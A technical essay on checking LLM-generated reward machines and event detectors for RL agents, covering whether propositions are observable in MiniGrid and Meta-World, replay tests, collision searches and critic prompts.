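|---|---|---|---|
| `has_key` | the carried object | shown on the agent's tile | no field; in DoorKey, inferable from the missing key tile |
| `is_door_in_env_open` | every cell of the grid | shown only while the door is visible | shown |
| `entered_goal_room` | the agent's absolute column | no field | given by the position of the agent's tile |

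The code for `has_key` reads simulator state, but whether the agent has the key can also be read from the observation in both views of DoorKey. Reading simulator state therefore doesn't settle whether a proposition can be detected from observations.

`is_door_in_env_open` returns true if any cell in the grid contains an open door. With the default view, an agent that has opened the door and turned away may get the same image as one that has never touched it. The agent's history still determines the function's value, because only the agent opens doors in DoorKey, and it has to face a door to open it.

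The reward machine doesn't need this memory. It uses the proposition only to move from $u_1$ to $u_2$, after the agent has taken the key. The door starts locked, so when it first opens, the agent is holding the key, the machine is in $u_1$, and the door is directly in front of the agent. A narrower proposition, "the door in front of the agent has just opened", is observation-readable and would produce the same sequence of machine states.

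`entered_goal_room` comes from UnlockToUnlock, where the agent has to open two doors in sequence. The function is one line that checks whether the agent's column is less than 5, under a comment that begins "Example check". With the default view, the agent doesn't observe its column, though it could keep track of its moves or notice that it has just walked through the red door, which leads to the goal room. The function is also only correct if the goal room is on the left, which is a problem unrelated to partial observability. If someone mirrored the map, the function would identify the wrong room as the goal, even with access to everything in the simulator. Running the code wouldn't reveal this unless somebody compared the output with what happened in the grid.

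Creus Castanver and colleagues do not say whether their MiniGrid agents had the default view or the full one. Their formalism gives the policy the environment state, which suggests the full view, but the library's default is the partial one. This uncertainty limits what their results show about detectability. Their agent reached near-perfect reward on three long tasks where all the baselines failed, so the labels were useful for training. But if the agent had the partial view, the machine state it received as an extra input sometimes contained information missing from its image, such as whether a door behind it was open.

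### A more generous interface

Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, shows how much the interface matters. According to Creus Castanver and colleagues, the agent receives a vector of 39 numbers: 18 for the current observation, 18 for the previous one and three for the coordinates of the goal. In each observation, four numbers describe the robot's hand (three coordinates and how far the gripper is open), and the other 14 give the positions and orientations of objects.

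The events in their Meta-World machine include `near_object`, `object_near_goal` and `grasp_success`. Each of the first two checks whether the distance between two points is below a threshold, and the observation vector contains the coordinates of both points. A language model could write these two events exactly as functions of the observation, except that it would have to choose the thresholds.

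It is less clear whether a function can detect `grasp_success`, because the vector contains no contact signal. A gripper that has closed next to an object may look much like one that has closed around it. But the vector includes the previous observation, so a function can check whether the object moves with the hand, though it will report the grasp slightly late.

The paper does not include the labeling code for Meta-World, so readers can't tell whether its functions use these 39 numbers or query the simulator directly. A real robot would have to estimate object positions from cameras, and errors in those estimates would affect the detection of all three events.

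### The observation-only test

Two changes turn the basic check into a test of detectability. The functions take `(prev_obs, action, obs)` instead of `env`, and the prompt lists the documented observation fields instead of the simulator's attributes. For MiniGrid, the prompt lists `image`, `direction` and `mission`, along with the number codes for objects and door states. ARM-FM's prompt already restricts the model to a list, so ARM-FM would need only a different list and function signature.

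These are the two propositions in the simulator version. `has_key` is equivalent to ARM-FM's function, and `key_in_box` searches the grid for a box and reads the attribute in which MiniGrid stores its contents:

```python
def has_key(env):
    held = env.carrying
    return held is not None and held.type == "key"

def key_in_box(env):
    cells = [env.grid.get(x, y)
             for x in range(env.width) for y in range(env.height)]
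    boxes = [c for c in cells if c is not None and c.type == "box"]
    return any(b.contains is not None and b.contains.type == "key"
               for b in boxes)
```

Both run without errors and are right at every step, as long as the box stays on the grid. With the new signature, they look like this:

```python
KEY, BOX = 5, 7

def has_key(prev_obs, action, obs):
    return bool(obs["image"][3, 6, 0] == KEY)    # the agent's own tile

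def key_in_box(prev_obs, action, obs):
    box_visible = (obs["image"][:, :, 0] == BOX).any()
    return bool(box_visible)                     # a guess
```

`has_key` is now even simpler. `key_in_box` can go wrong in two ways. If the model tries to read the contents, for example with `obs["box_contents"]`, Python raises an error and the audit has found the problem. If the model writes the version above, the code runs, returns true or false, and reads only permitted fields, but its answer is still a guess. In the variant where half of the boxes are empty, it is wrong for half of the closed boxes in view, and it returns false whenever the box is out of view, even if there is a key inside.

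The guess can go unnoticed in some test environments. In the original Key In Box, the key always starts in the box, and MiniGrid replaces a box with its contents when the agent opens it. Every visible box therefore contains the key, so the function is right whenever the box is in view.

The test therefore guarantees that a function uses only what the agent observes, but not that those observations are enough to determine the proposition. A prompt should at least let the model answer that the fields don't determine the value. Otherwise, a model that follows the instructions has to return a function for `key_in_box` that can only guess.

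The model could also propose the narrower event from earlier, that the agent opens a box and finds a key. The replacement of the box by its contents makes it readable in MiniGrid:

```python
TOGGLE = 5

def key_found_in_box(prev_obs, action, obs):
    before = prev_obs["image"][3, 5, 0]          # the tile in front
    after = obs["image"][3, 5, 0]
    return bool(before == BOX and action == TOGGLE and after == KEY)
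```

### Logging what the functions read

Python doesn't enforce a signature very strictly. A function that takes only observations can still reach the simulator through a global variable or an import. The safest arrangement is to record the observations and actions first and run the functions in a separate process that has no simulator in it. A small wrapper can then log which fields each function reads:

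```python
class LoggedObs:
    def __init__(self, fields, log):
        self._fields, self._log = fields, log

    def __getitem__(self, name):
        self._log.append(name)
        return self._fields[name]
```

The log is useful even when every read is legal. A function that reads no fields returns a constant or depends only on the action. One that reads `direction` will need a compass if someone later moves the task to a robot. One that reads only `mission` probably bases its label on the task description. For `image`, the wrapper records only that the function used the image, so identifying which tiles it used would require a second wrapper around the array.

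The list of fields has to include everything the agent receives, which may be more than the part called the observation. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (2026) reduces the radius within which the agent observes others, but notes that the action mask, which tells the agent which actions are available, may still reveal that it can attack an enemy outside this radius. The agent could then use the mask to detect a proposition like "an enemy is within range" even though the enemy is missing from the observation. An audit that left out the mask would wrongly reject the proposition.

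Documentation can also be wrong. An older version of Farama Foundation's Key In Box page lists the `toggle` action as unused, while the current page lists it as opening and closing doors. A model that relied on the older page would have no reason to look for the only action that opens the box. The functions therefore have to run in the environment, and someone should investigate any event that never fires.

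The test also has to be repeated when the interface changes. The same paper evaluates agents on an 8×8 DoorKey grid with the default view, a reduced 5×5 view and the full grid, and notes that the full grid changes the coordinates as well as the visibility. ARM-FM's `has_key` would return identical labels in all three settings because it never reads the observation. The observation version works with the default view and raises an error with the 5×5 view, which has no tile at position (3, 6). With the full grid it fails silently, because (3, 6) is a fixed cell of the map and the function returns whether the key is lying there.

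### Propositions that need memory

A function of one transition can't compute a history-readable proposition, so the signature above is too strict for some useful events. The solution is to pass a memory value from step to step. For the DoorKey door, one bit is enough:

```python
DOOR, OPEN = 4, 0

def door_is_open(memory, prev_obs, action, obs):
    tile = obs["image"][3, 5]                    # the tile in front
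    if tile[0] == DOOR:
        memory = bool(tile[2] == OPEN)
    return memory, memory                        # value, new memory
```

The memory starts as false because the door is locked at the beginning. The function updates it whenever the agent faces the door and otherwise keeps the last value. This is correct only because there is one door and only the agent opens or closes it. With a second actor in the grid, the same code would still run without errors but would sometimes give the wrong value.

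It makes sense to try the stateless signature first and allow memory only for the events that fail. The designer can then judge the vocabulary by how much memory its events need. `key_found_in_box` needs none, the door event needs one bit, and a version of `entered_goal_room` that tracks the agent's position needs coordinates and some knowledge of the map. If the memory starts to look like a copy of the simulator, a simpler event is probably better.

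### How reliable the generated code is

The 22 printed functions contain no invented attributes, but they are the final versions, corrected over several rounds, so they are weak evidence of how often first drafts contain them. In a larger test, Creus Castanver and colleagues had open models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Mistral families write reward machines, labeling functions and instructions for 1,000 tasks in XLand-MiniGrid, a grid world that generates tasks from a fixed set of goals and rules. Another language model judged whether the results were correct. Larger models did considerably better, and Mistral-Small was better at writing valid machines than at writing correct labeling code.

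This is evidence that labeling code is a separate source of error and should be checked separately. It is weaker evidence about detectability. XLand-MiniGrid defines its goals on the grid itself, and two of its fourteen non-trivial goals require the agent or an object to be at particular absolute coordinates. A function that reads these coordinates from the simulator correctly implements such a goal, whether or not the agent can observe them. The judge was also a language model, and it could assess the code without running it.

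A vision model isn't an easy replacement for the code, at least in MiniGrid. Creus Castanver and colleagues tried using CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, to reward an agent on three tasks. They based the reward at each step on how closely the image matched a description of the completed task, and the agent made no progress on any of the tasks. They suspect that CLIP struggles with spatial relations and with MiniGrid's abstract images. The experiment didn't test detectors for single events, which are an easier problem, but it shows that a model may be unable to use information that is present in an image.

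### Designs that build the restriction in

Some methods restrict the code's input from the start. In *OCALM* (2024), a language model writes reward functions over the objects in a scene instead of over the whole simulator. If the list of objects is extracted from the image, the code can use only what the image shows, but a list read from a game's memory may include objects that are off the screen or hidden behind something.

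*LIMEN* (2026) also has the language model generate the observation mapping, the code that determines what the agent observes. The model can then make `key_in_box` observation-readable by adding the box's contents to the observation. This works well in a simulator, but a robot would need a sensor that can detect what is inside a closed box, so each field in the generated observation needs the same scrutiny that a proposition would otherwise get.

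*Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) removes the separate labeling function and runs the machine directly on observations. Transition conditions can then refer only to quantities the agent receives, not to simulator state. A designer can still write a condition that stands for something the observation doesn't determine, such as "a box is visible" for "the key is in the box", and this guess then becomes the definition of the task.

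## Testing event detectors on recorded trajectories

The function that reports `key_in_box` whenever a box is in view runs without errors and reads only permitted fields. Its mistakes appear only when someone compares its output with the truth in episodes where some boxes are empty. A replay test makes this comparison on recorded trajectories. It needs only the detector's inputs and outputs, so it works for hand-written code, trained networks and vision-language models.

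### The procedure

1. Choose trajectories in which each event happens, and others in which it nearly happens.
2. Obtain trusted labels for every proposition, from simulator state or from people.
3. Run the detector on the recorded observations and actions, step by step, with no access to anything else.
4. For each proposition, report the base rate (the share of steps on which it is true), the recall (the share of those steps that the detector reports) and the precision (the share of the detector's reports that are correct).
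5. Look for detectors that never fire, always fire or fire late.
6. Search the recording for collisions.

Recording trajectories that contain the proposed events is harder in some environments than in others. In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) recorded a randomly acting agent in a grid world, where it walks onto enough objects by chance. Random movements of a robot arm almost never open a drawer, so in their robot environment they steered the arm by hand.

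Near misses are situations that a poor detector would mistake for the event, such as a window that is three-quarters open or a gripper that has closed beside an object. *FailBench* (2026), which tests whether vision-language models can tell from a recording if a robot completed its task, shows how much they matter. The models did well when they could identify the failure from which object had moved, but were close to chance when success depended on physical contact. On assembly tasks with a lot of contact, no model exceeded a balanced accuracy of 0.60 (the average of the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures, for which guessing scores 0.50). A test set whose failures all involve the wrong object would not have revealed this weakness.

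Adding extra events and near misses to the test set distorts the precision, so one has to recompute it for the base rate the agent will meet. With base rate $\pi$, recall $r$ and a false-positive rate $f$ (the share of steps without the event on which the detector fires anyway),

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

A detector with recall $r = 99\%$ and false-positive rate $f = 0.5\%$ has a precision of 99.5% if half of the test steps contain the event. If the event occurs on only 1% of steps, as a pickup might, precision falls to 67%, so about one in three reports is false.

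For the third step, the designer has to keep simulator state out of the detector's input, even when the labels come from that state. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) follows this rule in a study of robot episodes that were flagged as successes but may have failed. It trains one detector on 39 statistics of the arm's joint velocities and another on three features of the final camera image (the object's two image coordinates and its area), and tests both on 150 held-out episodes. Training a separate detector for each sensor is also useful for event vocabularies, since it can show which sensor an event needs.

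Scoring whole episodes can hide late detections. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) replays failure detectors at every step of recorded episodes and counts a failure as detected if the detector gives a warning at any step. Under this rule, a detector that fires at the right moment, one that fires 30 steps late and one that fires all the time score the same on a failed episode, so the work also reports detection time and the false alarm rate. Tests of detectors for a reward machine need at least this much detail, because the order of events can determine the reward. One can list the steps at which the proposition becomes true, find the detector's next report after each, and examine the delays.

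### Searching the recording for collisions

A low score can result from a bad detector or from observations that lack the necessary information. To check for missing information, the designer can search the recorded trajectories for collisions, which are pairs of steps with the same observation but different event labels. Any detector that reads only the current observation gets at least one step in each pair wrong.

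1. Draw a step at random from the recording.
2. Look for a step with the same observation in a different episode.
3. Compare the trusted labels of the two steps.

If the search finds no collision, the number of comparisons limits how high the collision rate is likely to be. Suppose a matched pair has different labels with probability $c$. The probability of seeing no collision in $n$ independent comparisons is $(1-c)^n$, which falls below 5% once $c$ is greater than $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$. For large $n$, this threshold is about $3/n$, because $\ln 20 \approx 3$. Zero collisions in 300 independent comparisons therefore support the claim, at 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of matched pairs collide.

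A bound on the collision rate also bounds the lowest possible error. If the proposition is true with probability $q$ given the observation, two independent situations with that observation disagree with probability $2q(1-q)$. The error floor for that observation is $m = \min(q, 1-q)$. Since $m$ is at most one half, $2m(1-m) \geq m$, so the disagreement rate is at least the floor. If the collision rate is at most 1%, the floor is therefore at most 1% too, at least for observations that recur. Steps whose observation appears in no other episode remain untested, and the audit should include a count of them.

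The main difficulty is that the pairs must be independent. Frames from one episode share everything that stayed the same during it, so they can't count as separate evidence about those things. Suppose the agent looks at the same closed box for 100 steps. These frames form 4,950 pairs, and none of them can collide, because nobody moves the key in the meantime. The formula would give a bound of 0.06%, even though the recording contains only one box with one set of contents.

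Pairing each episode with only one other avoids this. A thousand episodes give at most 500 such pairs, for a bound of 0.6%, however many frames they contain. Comparing every episode with every other is still useful for finding collisions, since a single collision is enough to reject the proposition as observation-readable, but the bound has to be calculated from the 500 pairs. If the episodes share something, such as a small set of fixed maps, even 500 overstates the number of independent pairs.

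Two complete histories rarely match, so history collisions are hard to find in recordings, but one can construct them with a simulator. For example, one can load the first state of an episode, move the key from the box to the floor of the next room, replay the same actions, and compare the observations with those from the original episode. If the observations are identical up to and including a step where the labels differ, the two histories collide. This counts only if episodes can start in both states, which they can't in the original Key In Box.

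Because camera noise rules out exact matches, an alternative is to train a classifier on the trusted labels and test it on episodes it hasn't seen. If it clearly beats the base rate and classifies near misses correctly, the images contain the information needed to detect the event. If it fails, the images may lack that information, or the classifier may be too small or have too little training data.

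### A vision-language model under replay

Parac, Ardon and colleagues report base rate, accuracy, precision and recall for each proposition in *RM-VLM*, using labels from the simulator as the reference. The detector is Gemma-4-31B, a vision-language model. It receives the frames of an episode, a description of the scene, a question about one proposition, and two reference frames, one in which the proposition is true and one in which it is false. It is prompted to briefly describe the visual evidence before each answer.

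GeoGrid is an 8×8 grid world with a circle and a triangle in each of three colours. Each of the five propositions is true when the agent is standing on an object with a particular property: red, green, blue, circle or triangle. The recording has 1,000 episodes with 46,890 transitions, and the model labelled every frame. The recorded agent stepped towards the next useful object with probability 0.7 and otherwise moved at random.

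OGBench-Scene is much harder to label. It simulates a robot arm with a drawer, a window, two lock buttons and a cube, and the recording has 1,000 trajectories with a million transitions. Parac and colleagues rendered new 336×336-pixel images from the stored simulator states, showed the model every tenth frame, and interpolated the labels in between. Even so, the labeling took about 70 GPU-hours.

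| Proposition | Base rate | Accuracy | Accuracy of always giving the commoner answer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoGrid, all five | 6.3% | 99.6% | 93.7% | 94.5% | 98.9% |
| GeoGrid, on a circle | 4.3% | 99.4% | 95.7% | 88.5% | 98.7% |
| OGBench-Scene, drawer unlocked | 51.8% | 98.3% | 51.8% | 98.7% | 98.0% |
| OGBench-Scene, drawer open | 31.9% | 74.6% | 68.1% | 56.3% | 90.1% |
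| OGBench-Scene, window fully open | 36.1% | 59.0% | 63.9% | 42.8% | 40.3% |

The fourth column follows from the base rates. The GeoGrid labels are very good, though slightly less good than their accuracy suggests. For circles, accuracy is 99.4% but precision is 88.5%, so about one report in nine is false. That comes to roughly 260 false reports in the recording, or one for every four episodes.

The window detector is less accurate than one that always outputs "no". Of 1,000 frames, 361 show a fully open window and 639 don't. The model detects 145 of the open windows and misses 216. It also labels the window as open in 194 of the other frames. It is therefore correct on $145 + 445 = 590$ frames (59.0%), while a constant "no" would be correct on 639 (63.9%). A constant "no" is useless for a reward machine, because the machine would never make a transition that requires an open window. The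 model's detections also carry very little information, since they raise the probability that the window is open only from 36% to 43%.

The drawer has a different problem. The model finds 90% of the open drawers, but it also calls about a third of the closed ones open. Someone who looked only at recall would be satisfied with it. A machine that rewards opening the drawer could pay out before the agent has touched it. (How much these errors cost the agent is a matter for the training runs.)

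The image probably does show whether the window is open. According to the scene description in the prompt, the window's handle is at the top of the frame when the window is closed and near the buttons when it is open. The model also identifies the colour that shows whether the drawer or the window is locked, with 98.3% and 97.0% accuracy respectively. So it seems to misjudge the position of a part whose colour it identifies well, which is a fault in the detector. A classifier trained on the simulator labels would check more directly whether the image shows the window's state.

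The stride of ten frames cannot explain the result either. Interpolation can only introduce errors in a gap between two labeled frames where the proposition changes, and each gap contains nine frames. A trajectory has about 1,000 frames and 100 such gaps. To produce a 41% error rate through interpolation alone, the window would have to change between fully open and not fully open in at least 46 of those gaps, which is implausible for a robot arm pushing a panel. A stride of ten would be a serious problem for short events, because an event that lasts one step usually falls between two labeled frames. Parac and colleagues labeled every frame in their third environment, where the propositions report pickups.

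Running a large model at every step of training is too slow, so the detector is a small neural network trained on the large model's labels. On GeoGrid, this distilled classifier makes almost no errors, and precision for circles rises from 88.5% to 100.0%. On OGBench-Scene, it reproduces most of the errors in its training labels. Accuracy for the window goes from 59.0% to 58.3%, and recall from 40.3% to 37.6%. Detection of the drawer improves somewhat, from 74.6% to 81.7%, but its precision is still only 64.2%.

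A likely explanation is that GeoGrid has very few different images. With ten fixed layouts and 64 cells for the agent, there are at most 640, and each appears about 70 times in the recording on average. The model labels each episode separately and may give the same image different labels. The distilled network can give each image only one label, so it tends towards the majority label, and occasional mistakes disappear. Mistakes remain where the model is wrong most of the time, as it is for open windows. Because distillation removes only some of the errors, the replay test has to cover the distilled network as well as its teacher.

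The same count also shows that the number of frames overstates the sample size. The GeoGrid test has almost 47,000 frames but no more than 640 distinct situations. This is enough for Parac and colleagues, who train and test their agents on the same ten layouts, but it provides little evidence of how well the detectors would work on a new layout.

### Where the trusted labels come from

An obvious objection is that the test is circular. It requires reliable labels, but designers use learned detectors because they have none. If they had reliable labels, they could feed them to the reward machine and would not need the detector.

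An audit needs far fewer labels than training does. Training with a reward machine requires a label at every step, for millions of steps, whereas 100 independent occurrences of an event are enough to measure a recall of about 90% to within six percentage points. Parac and colleagues rely on a small set of labeled trajectories to estimate each detector's true-positive and false-positive rates, which they use to maintain a belief over the reward machine's states.

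People can provide such a sample for windows and drawers, but not for closed boxes. Someone labeling images of a closed box has no more information about its contents than the detector has. If the annotator always guesses that the key is inside, the labels contain no collisions, and a detector that makes the same guess scores 100%. An annotator who sees the agent open the box at step 60 can go back and label the earlier steps, but boxes that the agent never opens stay unlabeled, and they may well differ from the others.

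Simulator labels don't have this weakness, because the simulator stores what is in the box. Using these privileged labels to grade the detector is harmless as long as the detector never receives them. But the audit covers only the simulator and its images. In the OGBench-Scene images that the model labeled, for instance, the robot arm is transparent. A real arm would sometimes hide the drawer or the window from the camera, so the detector would probably make more errors on a real robot, and replaying trajectories in this simulator can't show how many more. The labeling code can also be wrong, like ARM-FM's `entered_goal_room` on a mirrored map, in which case a perfect score means only that the detector has the same fault.

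### Checking programs without a label for every step

Detectors can also be tested with much weaker labels. In *Code as Reward*, Venuto, Islam and colleagues (2024) check generated programs knowing only that an expert completes the task and that a randomly acting agent rarely does. They give GPT-4 images of the start and completion of a task. The model proposes subtasks and writes a program for each that takes an image and returns whether the subtask is complete. These programs serve the same purpose as event detectors in a reward machine, and they use pixels rather than simulator state.

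The test uses two expert trajectories and 100 random ones. Each program must report completion in both expert trajectories and in fewer than 10% of the random ones. If a program fails, the model is asked to refine it.

Testing on random trajectories exposes programs that fire too easily. For the subtask of getting the key in MiniGrid, the model's first program checked whether the agent was close to the key. The random agent came close enough in 43% of its trajectories, so the program failed. The final version checks whether the key has disappeared from the image. In a task where a robot sorts blue blocks into a yellow square, a program treated all the blocks as one shape and miscalculated its centre. The miscalculated centre fell inside the square in more than 10% of the random trajectories, and this program also failed.

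First drafts were often wrong. By the paper's counts, the 20 programs had 59 failed attempts, and each of the eight completion checks failed at least twice. Some of these failures came from an earlier test of whether a program could find its object in the first image. The program for finding an M-shaped block failed most often, 11 times.

Passing on the expert trajectories is weak evidence that a program works, because there are only two of them. A program that misses the event in half of all expert episodes still has a 25% chance of passing. Passing on the random trajectories is stronger evidence, but it covers only situations that a random agent reaches, which include few of the near misses that matter late in a task. For example, a random arm may never lift a block over the edge of a bowl without dropping it in, so a program that can't distinguish this from dropping the block in would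 pass. The 10% limit can also reject a correct program if the subtask is so easy that a random agent often completes it.

Venuto and colleagues describe a gap of this kind themselves. In one task the robot has to put two or three red blocks into green bowls. If a program recognises only one of the blocks, it reports success as soon as that block is in a bowl. The program still passes on the expert trajectories, since the expert eventually moves every block, and it also passes on the random ones. They did not see this happen, but they suggest also checking that the program first reports success within a set number of frames of the end of the expert trajectory. This is an easy way to test for detectors that fire early. It needs no labels, but it assumes that the expert stops when the task is done.

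They also replayed the finished programs on trajectories from four policies of different skill: an expert, the same expert with 30% or 50% random actions, and a random agent. On the task of sorting blocks into the square, the rewards clearly separated all four. On two other tasks, the expert and the version with 30% random actions received similar rewards. Ranking policies this way is a useful sanity check, but a detector can rank them correctly and still be wrong about the step at which each event happens.

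### Behaviour that is not in the recording

The rates above depend on the recorded behaviour as well as on the detector. Suppose a detector for `door_opened` fires by mistake whenever the agent stands in one particular corner, and the recorded agent was there on one step in a thousand. The replay test gives a false-positive rate of only 0.1%. But the reward machine gives the next agent a reward for this event. If that agent finds the corner, it has no reason to leave, and nearly all of the detector's reports are then false. Training pushes the agent towards such mistakes, and the recording may contain few or none of them.

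*Ground-Compose-Reinforce* trains detectors on trajectories labeled by a trusted, hand-written function, then uses the detectors in place of that function while agents learn new tasks. Its version of GeoGrid places six objects at random in each episode, and the recorded data contains 5,000 trajectories of 100 steps each. Its robot environment, DrawerWorld, has two drawers and three boxes. The 350 DrawerWorld trajectories were steered by hand from random starting configurations, and the operator never deliberately handles more than one box in a trajectory. From these, a small network learns to detect 11 propositions: which drawers are open, which boxes the robot has lifted, and which box is in which drawer.

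Li and colleagues held out 10% of the trajectories to choose settings such as the learning rate. Holding out whole trajectories is the right way to split this data, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and a random split of frames would put near-copies of the training data in the test set. They then retrained the detectors on all the trajectories, so the held-out ones can't independently test the final versions. Their main evidence that the detectors work is indirect, and comes from training agents on the detectors' output and measuring the reward these agents would have earned under the true labels.

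The detectors worked surprisingly well even when agents behaved differently from the recorded trajectories. On a task that gives one point for every step on which the robot holds up the red box, agents scored 1,538 points on average, compared with 736 in the best recorded trajectory. Agents also learned to pick up all three boxes in order, which doesn't happen in any recorded trajectory. On a third task, lifting a green box that may be in a closed drawer, they averaged 0.61 out of 1, and it isn't clear how much of the shortfall is due to the detectors.

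One of the baselines did much worse. It used the same recordings to train a single network that predicts the reward for each whole task from the history of observations. In DrawerWorld, agents trained on this network collected high predicted rewards but almost none according to the true labels. This is an example of the corner problem, because the agents found behaviour that the network wrongly rewarded. The result shows that a model fitted to a recording can be badly wrong about the agents that learn from it, but it doesn't show that event detectors fail in this way, since the network didn't detect individual events.

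A detector's good results on the recordings it was built for are weak evidence about how it will do on other recordings. Venuto and colleagues made all keys and doors in their MiniGrid tasks yellow, and the programs look for yellow shapes, so their test results don't carry over to a blue key. In *FailBench*, all general-purpose models except the smallest outscored every detector fine-tuned for robot failures. Five of those detectors can be compared directly with the models they were fine-tuned from, and all five did worse.

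The practical response is to repeat the replay test during training, on episodes from the current agent. This takes little effort in a simulator, which provides the labels automatically. On a robot, people can review a sample of the steps at which the detector fired, perhaps 100 per round. This measures precision, which is more urgent here because an agent exploits a detector through false reports. Measuring missed events would also require reviewing steps at which the detector did not fire. Each round covers only the behaviour so far, and the agent can find a new detector error to exploit in the next update.

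## Finding propositions that refer to hidden state

A reviewer, who can be a person or a language model, can find many hidden-state propositions using only the list of propositions and a description of what the agent observes. For example, the reviewer can tell without running an episode that an image of a closed box doesn't show its contents. This review can be done before the other tests are ready, since a replay test requires a recording and trusted labels, and the observation-only test requires code. The review produces an argument about each proposition, which can be wrong if the reviewer has misunderstood the environment.

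### Questions for each proposition

The reviewer answers four questions in writing:

1. Which field of the observation shows the value, and at which steps?
2. What could change the value without the agent seeing it, including before the first step?
3. Which observation would settle the value, and can the agent get it before the machine needs the value?
4. Which facts about the environment do these answers rely on?

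If some field shows the value at every step, or in every transition, the proposition is observation-readable. If no field does, but the starting value is known and only the agent's actions can change it, the proposition is history-readable. In most other cases it is a hidden-state proposition, and the reviewer should be able to describe a history collision.

Someone can later check either kind of answer, by writing a function that reads the field the reviewer named or by trying to construct in the simulator the collision the reviewer described.

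*Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) describes what agents can't observe in several benchmarks. In ScienceWorld, where the agent reads text descriptions of its surroundings, hidden state includes unexplored rooms, the contents of containers, and internal thermodynamic or chemical states. In World of Workflows, where the agent operates business software, a tool reports that an operation succeeded, but not that background rules have also changed permissions or records elsewhere. A proposition about any of these should be checked more carefully.

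### Two boxes and a door

Take the task "find the key hidden in one of two boxes and open the door". We assume a MiniGrid room with a red box, a blue box and a locked door. The key is equally likely to be in either box, the agent has the default 7×7 view, and nobody else is in the grid. As in Key In Box, opening a box replaces it with its contents. A language model might propose these six propositions:

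| Proposition | Where it shows | Unseen changes | What settles it | Verdict | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `has_key` | the agent's own tile | none | any image | observation-readable | keep |
| `box_opened`, true at that step | the tile in front, before and after the action | none | the same two images | observation-readable | keep |
| `door_open` | the door's tile, while in view | none | facing the door | history-readable | one bit of memory, or "the door has just opened" |
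| `key_located`, true once the agent has opened either box | no single field | none | opening either box | history-readable | one bit of memory |
| `key_in_red_box` | nowhere while the box is closed | someone placed the key before the first step | opening either box | hidden-state | "the agent opens the red box and finds the key" |
| `at_box_with_key` | the box's tile, but not its contents | someone placed the key before the first step | opening either box | hidden-state | `at_closed_box`, or drop |

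These verdicts are reasoning from the task description and MiniGrid's interface. They aren't measurements, and running the environment could prove some of them wrong.

The proposition `at_box_with_key` combines two claims, that the agent is next to a box and that the box contains the key, and the image shows only the first. A hasty reviewer would probably pass it because its name suggests a position, which the agent can see. Splitting such propositions at every "and" or "with" and reviewing each part helps catch this mistake. A hidden part is only a warning sign, though, because "the agent opens the red box and the key is inside" also has one and can be detected when the box opens.

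`key_located` depends on the answer to the last question. An agent that opens the red box and finds it empty can infer that the key is in the blue one, but only because the task description guarantees that one of the boxes contains it. If the key were missing in some episodes, finding one box empty would not be enough to locate it. Recording such assumptions lets the next person see which verdicts to reconsider when the environment changes.

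### What ARM-FM's critics look for

ARM-FM already includes a review, in which a second model criticises the reward machine and the model that wrote it makes revisions, over several rounds. A person can replace the critic in any round. For DoorKey, Creus Castanver and colleagues report that a human check confirmed the result after three iterations.

The critic of the reward machine checks six things: compactness, whether the events are true-or-false conditions rather than raw actions, coverage of possible changes, rewards and penalties, the logic of the task, and format. The critic of the labeling code checks four:

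- fidelity, meaning that each function has the name of its event and returns true exactly when the condition holds in the environment state
- coverage, with one function for every event and no extra functions
- correct use of the environment interface
- clear code in the required format

Neither prompt includes a check for whether the agent can observe the event. The interface check comes closest, but it describes the simulator's interface rather than the agent's observations. If the prompt for a task with boxes listed the attribute that stores a box's contents, `key_in_box` would pass this check.

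Two of the instructions may even encourage propositions that refer to hidden state. The fidelity check compares each function with the environment state, so a critic following it would reject a version of `key_in_box` that returns true only once the agent has seen the key. The critic of the machine also looks for missing events and suggests additional rewards. For a task with a hidden key, `at_box_with_key` is an obvious way to reward progress earlier. This is an inference from the prompts, since none of the printed machines is for a task with a key in a closed box.

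Adding the four questions to the critic's prompt would be easy, because the prompt already describes an interface and asks for specific fixes. The critic would also need the list of fields the agent receives.

### What people and a judge model corrected

Creus Castanver and colleagues also list where people intervened. They did so in three of the seven groups of tasks:

| Task | Fault | Human correction |
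|---|---|---|
| UnlockPickup | the machine ignored the agent dropping the key | add a transition for lost progress |
| KeyCorridor | too few intermediate rewards | reward progress such as crossing doors or entering new rooms |
| Meta-World | the agent settled for grasping the object without moving it to the goal | rescale the rewards |

None of these corrections concerns observability. For Meta-World, the paper says that the events themselves seemed appropriate but doesn't say by what criterion. The list covers only the faults people noticed, so it is weak evidence that the events were detectable. Because the labels came from code with access to the simulator, an event the agent couldn't observe would not have produced an error for anyone to notice.

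KeyCorridor also shows a problem that reviewing propositions one at a time would miss. The agent has to explore side rooms to find a hidden key. The final machine gives its first reward when the agent stands in the purple doorway without the key, and its second when the agent gets the key. The agent can detect when it walks into a purple doorway, but if the key is always behind that door, rewarding only that door reveals the key's location. The model that wrote the machine received a picture of the environment as well as the task description, so it may have had information about the map that the agent lacked. If the key's room varied between episodes, the same machine would sometimes reward the wrong door. A reviewer therefore has to check how each event was chosen as well as whether the agent can detect it.

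Nobody intervened for the 1,000 XLand-MiniGrid tasks. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, a language model that had not written any of the results, judged them. The paper doesn't include the judge's prompt or a score for whether the agent could observe the events.

### Comparing a generated vocabulary with an expert's

Parac and Ardon tested generated vocabularies more directly. They had Gemma-4-31B write propositions for twelve tasks in three environments, with ten runs per task, and compared the results with propositions written by experts. The two lists can express the same thing with different propositions. In GeoGrid, for example, the experts use three colours and two shapes, while the model writes one proposition for each of the six objects. To compare the lists, the same model translated each generated proposition into a logical formula over the expert ones, such as "red and circle".

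In every run, the generated propositions could express all the expert propositions that the tasks required. The model wrote 173 propositions and used all but one in at least one of the machines it then built. Of the 120 machines, 114 were equivalent to the expert's, meaning they accepted the same shortest label sequences, up to length 15. The other six were malformed, for example because two transitions could apply at once. When the model received the expert propositions instead of writing its own, all 120 machines were equivalent.

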